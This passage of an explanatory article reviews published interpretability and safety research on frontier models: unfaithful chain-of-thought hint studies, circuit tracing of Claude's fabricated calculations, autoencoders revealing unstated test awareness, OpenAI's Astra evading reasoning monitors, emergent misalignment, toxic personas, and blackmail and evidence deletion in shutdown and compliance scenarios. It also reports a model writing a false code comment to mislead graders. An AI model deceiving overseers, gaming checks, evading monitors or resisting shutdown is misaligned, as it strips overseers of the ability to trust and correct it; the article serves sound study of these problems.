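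His team found that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". When the researchers steered Qwen away from these tokens, it missed more puns. They could have made this discovery sound much more certain by leaving out three facts that they reported: steering at any single position did nothing, removing the tokens altogether had little effect, and they had picked the printed examples by hand.

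Checking the method is fairly easy. Nanda found that a coding agent could build a J-lens from the paper quite well, though he recommended testing the result. Ten prompts work almost as well as the original 1,000. Anthropic has also put J-lens readings for open models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals, and had earlier released its circuit-tracing tools. *J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

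Nanda also wanted to build a J-lens for Google's Gemini. But as with circuit tracing, outsiders can't check the results on Claude itself, because they can't repeat the swaps on Sonnet 4.5 or search the model's J-lens readings for words that Gurnee and colleagues didn't think to report. An outside evaluator with access to Claude could do both, using prompts and words chosen beforehand.

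## What have developers published about unfaithful reasoning in their own models?

People can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, without a J-lens. Developers check this text, often with automated monitors, for signs that a model is cheating or exceeding its instructions. The check is useful only if the text is faithful, meaning it reports what produced the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results that make their own models' reasoning text look less trustworthy.

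Some of these results come from behavioural tests, in which researchers change a prompt and see how the output changes. Anyone who can use the model can run these tests. Other results come from reading the model's activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Planting the answer

In April 2025 Anthropic announced *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and then added hints about the answers. In some prompts they wrote that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and in others they put the answer in made-up metadata. In a more worrying kind of hint, they told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it. Some of the hints were deliberately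 wrong.

The researchers first checked that the model had really used the hint, for example by switching from D to the hinted C. Then they looked for a mention of the hint in the chain of thought:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{answers that used the hint and mentioned it}}{\text{answers that used the hint}}$$

When a hint affected the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. These figures exclude questions on which the hint had no effect, so they don't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning is false.

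| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Potentially harmful prompts | 20% | 29% |
| The group that includes "unauthorized access" | 41% | 19% |

The first and last rows come from Anthropic's announcement, and the middle one from The Decoder, a technology news site. If all the figures are right, Anthropic illustrated worrying hints in its public summary with an example on which Claude did unusually well and beat its competitor. But Anthropic gave the unflattering averages first.

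The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also tried training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first but never got above 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude to cheat by rewarding it for wrong answers that matched hints. Claude learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Often it made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, the wrong answer, and Claude writes a long argument for fish.

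Anthropic acknowledged that the situations were contrived and that multiple-choice quizzes are unlike real work. The most important limitation is probably that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. A model that must work through a long problem in writing may be unable to leave out what it relied on.

Outside researchers can repeat this kind of test on open models. Young (2026) did so with 12 of them in *Lie to Me*, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1 was one of the 12, so it scored at least slightly higher than in Anthropic's test. Some of the variation comes from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found some acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts,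 but a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

How often a model appears to disclose a hint also depends on whether people read its reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Reasoning text can therefore be much more informative than the answer and still omit influences. The 25% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet applies to one model and one way of counting, but the general finding that models sometimes leave out what influenced them has held up well.

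The study was moderately embarrassing for Anthropic because it found that Claude concealed its use of hints more often than a Chinese competitor's model did. Anthropic also had little new method to advertise, since the researchers had adapted the hint test from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. Even so, the company ended its announcement by inviting readers to apply for research jobs, including on this topic. The press treated the problem as one that reasoning models share and credited Anthropic with finding it. VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic had slipped the models "a cheat sheet", and TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time* said the company was "known for publicizing its introspective research".

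### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Hint tests show that a hint affected a model's answer, but not how the model used the hint. Anthropic published some evidence about this a week before it announced the hint study. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used circuit tracing to examine the internal workings of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers drew attribution graphs from a "replacement model", in which 30 million features replace the original's neurons. Because the replacement only approximates the original, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

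Anthropic's 2025 paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares three pieces of Claude's written reasoning with graphs of the model's internal computation. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

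In the last case, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. (The cosine is about 0.755 if 23,423 is in radians.) The graph showed that Claude had worked backward from the user's answer, combining the 4 with the 5 from the coming multiplication to produce 4/5, or 0.8.

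Two further tests support this account. When the researchers turned down the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new answer. In the square-root problem, Claude stuck with the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

Changing the suggestion is a behavioural test, and it would have been enough to show that Claude was following the user. The internal evidence also shows that Claude divided by 5. It is less certain that Claude was bluffing about the calculator, because the researchers only failed to find a calculation and said they couldn't rule out one that their method had missed. Nanda described the same difficulty with using interpretability to show that a model isn't deceptive.

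Circuit tracing gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are successes. In the cosine example, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, so an auditor who suspects nothing in particular has a harder job. The graphs don't show why Claude paid attention to the user's answer, because the replacement model reuses the original's attention (which earlier tokens it draws on) without explaining it. According to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

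Anthropic's public summary gives a simpler example, in which Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It learned to explain addition from people's writing but had to develop its own way of adding, so its explanation is wrong but not deceptive in any ordinary sense.

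These findings did Anthropic little harm, since few customers will leave because a small model made up a cosine calculation. They were also very good advertising for circuit tracing. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that its researchers could catch the model "in the act" of making up fake reasoning, and it ended with a hiring notice.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces English instead of a diagram. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model to work together. The first, called the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short passages about them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the activations. If $h$ is the original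 list of activations, $V(h)$ is the text and $R(V(h))$ is the rebuilt list, training makes this error small:

$$\text{average of } \|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. That means the text contains a lot of information about them, but it doesn't mean that what the text says is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Peruvian" whenever it should have written "Korean" and the other way round, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The error would be exactly the same. More generally, if $s$ is any reversible way of scrambling the text, a verbalizer that applies $s$ and a reconstructor that undoes it give

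$$R(s^{-1}(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

so the reconstruction error can't distinguish a true description from a consistent code.

The explanations stay readable in practice because the researchers taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 before the main training, and during it penalised text that strayed too far from ordinary writing. But these measures favour explanations that sound plausible, and those can still be false. To get the summaries, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They wrote that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduced unknown biases.

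Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a sentence tests whether the sentence identifies the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. They see the same problem in chains of thought, where people take text that training has linked to a process as a report on that process. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, versus 0.1% by chance. But simple probes were better at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev took the high score mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

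Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had said much the same about their own training goal, and they checked the explanations where they could. Explanations often describe the text the model is reading, so a grader can check them against it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, but specific details such as quotations and numbers were right only 24% of the time. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training does favor true claims somewhat, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

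Researchers disagree about whether more training increases false claims in activation explanations. For Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it rose in open models. They proposed a training method that accounts for the whole range of activations an explanation could fit, and reported that it slows the increase without making the explanations less useful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately, which makes sense because an explanation can get the subject right but invent the details.

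The best evidence for the method comes from predictions that the researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations repeatedly suggested that the model represented the user as "really" a Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared in its output. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples whose prompts had been translated but whose replies had not.

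### Did Claude Opus 4.6 know it was being tested?

Developers test a model in invented situations and hope it behaves the same way in real ones. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and its chain of thought won't reveal this if it doesn't mention the test. One of Anthropic's tests gives the model information it could use for blackmail: an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the verbalizer produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

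Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such awareness in 16 of Anthropic's evaluations. They picked 50 tokens at random from each Opus 4.6 transcript and used the verbalizer to explain the activations at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if another model classified any of the 50 explanations that way. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in writing.

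Counting a transcript on the strength of one explanation in 50 makes false alarms more likely. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly suggested a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would still be flagged:

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

For comparison with ordinary work, the researchers checked 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff and flagged two, or 4%, which they took as the approximate level of noise. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence. Some evaluations had much higher rates. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of whether Claude destroys files, compared with less than 1% for conversations on claude.ai.

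The recognition may instead have come from the verbalizer, which is a copy of Claude with a lot of knowledge about benchmarks. For example, the verbalizer's explanation "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but the verbalizer might have inferred this from activations that represented only the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this less likely because the verbalizer receives a single token's activations and not the whole conversation, but they described that argument as speculation.

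They also tried to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. Steering it towards that suspicion raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. This shows that the verbalizer can detect a signal strengthened by steering, but it is weaker evidence about what the model thought on its own. In a more natural experiment, they rewrote the test questions to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

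This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a test as a test without saying so. It doesn't show that the model behaved well because of that, or how often the model was aware. On the blackmail test, the measure missed suspicions that the model had stated in writing. The paper recommends using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions, and calls the rule about any of 50 tokens arbitrary. But Anthropic wrote in the public announcement that the method indicates Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems", which many readers would take as the kind of absolute figure the paper warns against.

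A second finding reflected worse on Claude's character. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code asserting that it hadn't. According to the verbalizer's text, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model's visible reasoning didn't mention this. Nobody can check that account of the model's intention against what the model wrote, although the false line itself can be read in the code.

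These results are more damaging than a model's bluff about a cosine, because they weaken the tests that Anthropic uses to argue that its models are safe. They also made the new method look like the way to find the problem. Anthropic introduced the autoencoders in its announcement as a method that "does speak for itself—literally", and the paper's acknowledgments include the company's communications team, for supporting public communication of the research. The Decoder called the findings proof that visible reasoning was unreliable, and said the same method could be a way forward.

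In a personal blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach complains that the announcement omits three structural problems that the paper acknowledges. The criticism is partly fair. The announcement doesn't mention that the verbalizer might infer things that aren't in the activations, but it does say that the explanations can be wrong, that false claims about the model's reasoning are hard to verify, and that researchers try to corroborate findings before fully trusting them. It also reports a modest success rate for the method's most impressive use. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to discover it. With the autoencoders but without the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

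### OpenAI's disclosure about Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors.

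These were behavioural tests, so they can't show what happened inside Astra when its chain of thought left something out. Monitorability also differs from faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit a great deal and still contain enough for a monitor to notice bad behaviour. OpenAI added that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also said that it had found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. These points matter, but a developer wants a monitor mainly for when other safeguards fail.

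The overview says monitorability "has decreased", while the model card, according to The Stack, calls it a "substantial decrease". In the overview, the decrease is fifth in a list of seven points, four of which describe ways in which Astra is better than Sol. It comes just after a point about OpenAI monitoring Astra more widely for misaligned behaviour. The disclosure is still easy to find because it has its own numbered heading.

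Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had co-written a paper the previous year calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI had also promised more monitoring for Astra only days before the release. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called the loss of monitorability one of the model's most controversial features.

OpenAI was already facing criticism over whether people could read its models' reasoning. Earlier that week, The Information had reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", in which a block of layers runs repeatedly on its own output before the model writes anything. This makes a model cheaper to run, but people can't read the intermediate steps. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if The Information's report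 was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

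Of the four publications, OpenAI's was probably the most damaging. It concerned a flagship model on the day customers began to get it, and a safeguard the company was relying on after a serious incident. But the press had already reported the design, so it is hard to say how much of the criticism the disclosure caused. The disclosure also did little to advertise a method, because OpenAI had no new tool to offer. It said only that the results showed the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later, which might help outsiders judge whether the looped layers contributed to the decline.

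## What have developers published about misaligned personas in their own models?

A chain of thought that omits a hint misleads people about one answer, while a bad persona, meaning a character or set of traits that a model takes on, shapes its behaviour across many tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on what such personas look like inside a model. In much of it, the researchers gave the model the bad persona themselves or studied another company's model.

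### Bad code and bad character

Outside researchers discovered the effect that started this research. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It praised Nazi ideology, recommended crimes and said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered this way, while the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time after the same training.

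Betley and colleagues call it emergent misalignment when training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly elsewhere. The insecure code alone doesn't seem to cause it. When they trained on the same code but had the user request it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, the model answered the open questions normally. They suspect the assistant's apparent intention is what matters.

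### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside OpenAI's own models. It first showed that GPT-4o became misaligned not only after training on insecure code, but also after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One version trained on wrong car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had the same effect, and the model's chain of thought sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

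To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They gave the model 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and calculated how much the average strength of each feature had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}(\text{after}) - \overline{f_i}(\text{before})$$

A rise in activation doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so the researchers took 1,000 features with large rises and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They named these features only afterward, based on the texts that activated each one most strongly.

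The most powerful of the ten features activated most strongly on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained versions. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

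They attribute the effect to the many characters GPT-4o learned to imitate from human writing, including nasty ones. Training on bad answers strengthens whichever characters would give such answers, and those characters have other bad habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found good support for this in four open models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in normal models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

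OpenAI may not have needed an autoencoder. In a study published around the same time, Soligo and others found a direction with similar effects by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues describe this study but say that autoencoders helped them make faster progress than simpler approaches. They also acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy because they already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it at will, and had a copy of the model from before it appeared.

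### How little retraining reversed it

OpenAI's most reassuring result was how quickly the misalignment went away. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues retrained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, the misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice instead left the score at 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps, and Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining won't necessarily fix other forms of misalignment.

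Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put this kind of remedy to a harder test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they told it to answer inside a code template, the rate rose about tenfold to 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. That rate is still low, but a GPT-4o that had not been trained on the insecure code gave none.

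Mixing good data with the bad was much less effective. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the template. In OpenAI's own mixing experiment, which combined insecure with secure code, misalignment appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure. OpenAI asked its questions in the ordinary way, so it may have missed some misalignment.

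Wang and colleagues did find a possible way to catch such cases. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, even though the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. This is probably the paper's best argument for looking inside the model.

### An accidental fault at OpenAI

The same paper reports unintended misalignment in a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to answer every request and uses for internal evaluations. Before any further training, 7% of its test answers counted as misaligned. In about half of these, the model responded to a harmless question about a personal problem by recommending suicide and giving detailed instructions. When the researchers trained it on harmless text written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level.

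This is much more embarrassing than making a model evil on purpose, and OpenAI offered no specific fix, but the public never used this version. OpenAI put the details in an appendix but didn't hide the suicide recommendations, which the main text mentions twice.

### Anthropic's persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, appeared a month after OpenAI's paper and uses a simpler method. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which borrows it, gives the steps. For a trait such as evil, researchers write one instruction telling the model to show the trait and another telling it not to. They collect the model's responses to both, average the activations in a layer over each set, and subtract:

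$$v_\ell = \overline{a_\ell}(Y^+) - \overline{a_\ell}(Y^-)$$

Here $Y^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $Y^-$ is the set that don't, and $\overline{a_\ell}$ is the average activation in layer $\ell$. The result is a direction for the trait, which researchers can use like a probe. If a model's responses move steadily further along the "evil" direction during training, the model is probably acquiring the trait.

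Researchers can also add the direction to the activations or subtract it. Betley and colleagues report that doing this during or after training changes the level of emergent misalignment. A developer could therefore try to prevent a bad trait as well as remove one. The method requires few enough resources for outsiders to use it widely. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits in open models. But a model told to be evil may act like an exaggerated villain, and a direction found this way could miss a model that does harm politely.

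Anthropic's experiments appear to have used other companies' open models and not Claude. Anthropic would have had a good reason to choose open models, since outsiders can repeat the experiments on them. But if it did not test Claude, the paper is a contribution to safety research but hardly self-criticism, because it reveals no fault in anything Anthropic sells.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of...*, researchers at Anthropic, Oxford and the MATS training programme later tested 275 roles on Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, none of them Anthropic's own models. They found a direction in the models' activations, the "Assistant Axis", that runs from roles like tutor and adviser to ghosts and hermits. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like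 conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, and sometimes began to reinforce users' delusions. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Claude may have the same problem, but the study doesn't show that it does.

### Desperation in Claude

Anthropic's strongest persona research on Claude itself is a 2026 study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about people feeling each of 171 emotions, then used its activations on the stories to find a direction for each emotion.

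They then gave the model a version of Anthropic's blackmail test, in which it faces being shut down. An unreleased early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. The "desperate" direction became strongly active while the model considered what to do, and returned to its usual level when it went back to ordinary emails. The model chose blackmail more often when this direction was turned up, and less often when "calm" was turned up. Anthropic said the released version rarely behaves this way.

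A second test used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Turning up the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more. In some cases its writing stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of trouble. Anthropic proposed monitoring these directions to catch dangerous behaviour before it happens.

Several critics doubt that the directions stand for emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats part of the procedure with word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. These vectors identified emotions about as well as Claude's activations had, even in texts that never named the emotion. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and wife and faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate". *Do Large Language Models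 Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for the claim that Claude's states work like human emotions.

Neither objection affects the steering results, which matter most for safety. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the more practical problem that the "desperate" direction may track a kind of situation, such as being cornered, that happens to resemble human desperation. Strengthening that direction would still cause blackmail. But a monitor built on it could miss dangerous situations that don't resemble any human emotion, so the direction's name affects how much a developer should trust the monitor.

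### Whose faults are they?

| Finding | Model | How the fault arose | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Researchers trained the model on bad answers | Retraining on good answers |
| Suicide recommendations | Internal version of GPT-4o | By accident | None |
| Drift out of the assistant role | Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 | During conversations on certain subjects | Limiting activations along one direction |
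| Blackmail | Unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In a scenario designed to tempt the model | Monitoring for "desperate" |

A developer can report a fault in a model it has released, a fault it deliberately produced in a test model, or a fault in someone else's model. Only the first is plainly unflattering, because customers may already have relied on the model. None of the findings in the table quite fits that category. The suicide recommendations and the blackmail come closest, since nobody trained the models to do these things, but OpenAI kept the version with the fault for internal use, and Anthropic says it released a better-behaved version.

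Faults produced on purpose are still worth studying, much as medical researchers study diseases they have given to mice. They can also be slightly embarrassing for the developer. Outsiders produced emergent misalignment through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service, and Wang and colleagues warn that someone could get past the safeguards on such a service with bad training data that looks innocent.

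Anthropic's most unflattering interpretability result about a released model came from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic also publishes bad news about Claude's conduct in ways that don't require interpretability research. In *Claude's Constitution*, it promises openness about where the model's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. Its *Alignment* page, about the team that works on Claude's "ideal persona", lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use.

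### A problem and its cure

Most of these publications offer a remedy along with the problem, which isn't necessarily a publicity tactic. Researchers show that a feature causes bad behaviour by turning it down and seeing whether the behaviour stops, so the same experiment also demonstrates a remedy. A developer that found a fault and didn't look for a remedy would also deserve criticism.

The reassurance can still go further than the evidence. OpenAI's abstract ends by stating that a few hundred harmless examples efficiently restore alignment, but the warning that this may not work for other kinds of misalignment comes much later. The idea of a persona is also comforting, because it suggests that bad behaviour comes from one character whom the developer can turn down. But OpenAI found ten features that produced different kinds of bad behaviour, which suggests that the causes are more complicated.

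Readers' reactions probably depend on who they are. A commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, *how emotions affect llms*, concluded from the emotion study that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. The Decoder began its article with the blackmail, and its readers may well have found the study more alarming than reassuring.

Anthropic has used one of the remedies, "inoculation prompting", in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. This means telling a model during training that a bad behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, is allowed, so that it can learn the behaviour without also learning that it is a bad character. Anthropic reported that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it could leave some behind. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling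 it to be malicious, the model behaved well under ordinary conditions but gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". That instruction had no such effect on the original model.

In their first experiments, unlike in Anthropic's training, the model learned from answers it had not written. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, harmless variations on the training instruction no longer produced misaligned answers. The exact instruction still did so 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model.

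## Do interpretability findings change what is released, and who checks them?

No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of something it found inside a model. Anthropic has given interpretability findings the most visible role. It reports them in its system cards alongside behavioural tests, and says it has used some of them to fix problems during training.

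### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model often wrote that it was being tested, and that it rarely misbehaved when it wrote this. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on suspecting a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what Anthropic believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model, which examines the model's internals as well as its outputs.

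The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one, looking for features that had become more active on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Several of the ten largest increases were in features for fake or fictional content. On one set of tests, they measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the increase can't have come from the model reading its own remarks about being tested. Another feature that became more active was one for discussions of AI safety and text from LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the subject.

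They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. To do this, they altered the model's scores for the possible next tokens:

$$\text{new score} = \text{score}_{4.5} + \alpha\,(\text{score}_{4.5} - \text{score}_{4})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles every difference between it and Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model said more often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was in a test, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one.

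In the main experiment, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that might support this awareness, one at a time, and counted how often it did something misaligned, such as deleting evidence. Ten of the directions were autoencoder features. The other four, like persona vectors, came from subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. One such pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

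| Test | Normal model mentioned a test | Misaligned, normal | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

In one synthetic scenario, the model is a company's assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose the leak, but the model can delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", it deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

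Strong steering can damage a model, so the researchers also steered along ten randomly chosen features. None of these produced a misaligned action on the synthetic tests. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which direction they suppress, but it doesn't prove that the directions represent only test awareness. Anthropic acknowledged that a direction might mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent.

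Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 even with its awareness suppressed. The synthetic tests offer weaker reassurance than this suggests. Nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, so the true rates behind the 9% and 11% results could easily be the same. Suppressing one direction may also leave some awareness in place. The sabotage test is better evidence that the model had improved, because the gap there was much larger.

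Steering shows what happens when someone interferes with a model, but not what the features do in ordinary operation. To find out, the researchers took 1,000 answers from the earlier version and checked whether four of the features predicted misbehaviour when the model hadn't mentioned a test. The features predicted it slightly better than chance, so they explain only a little of why the model sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly.

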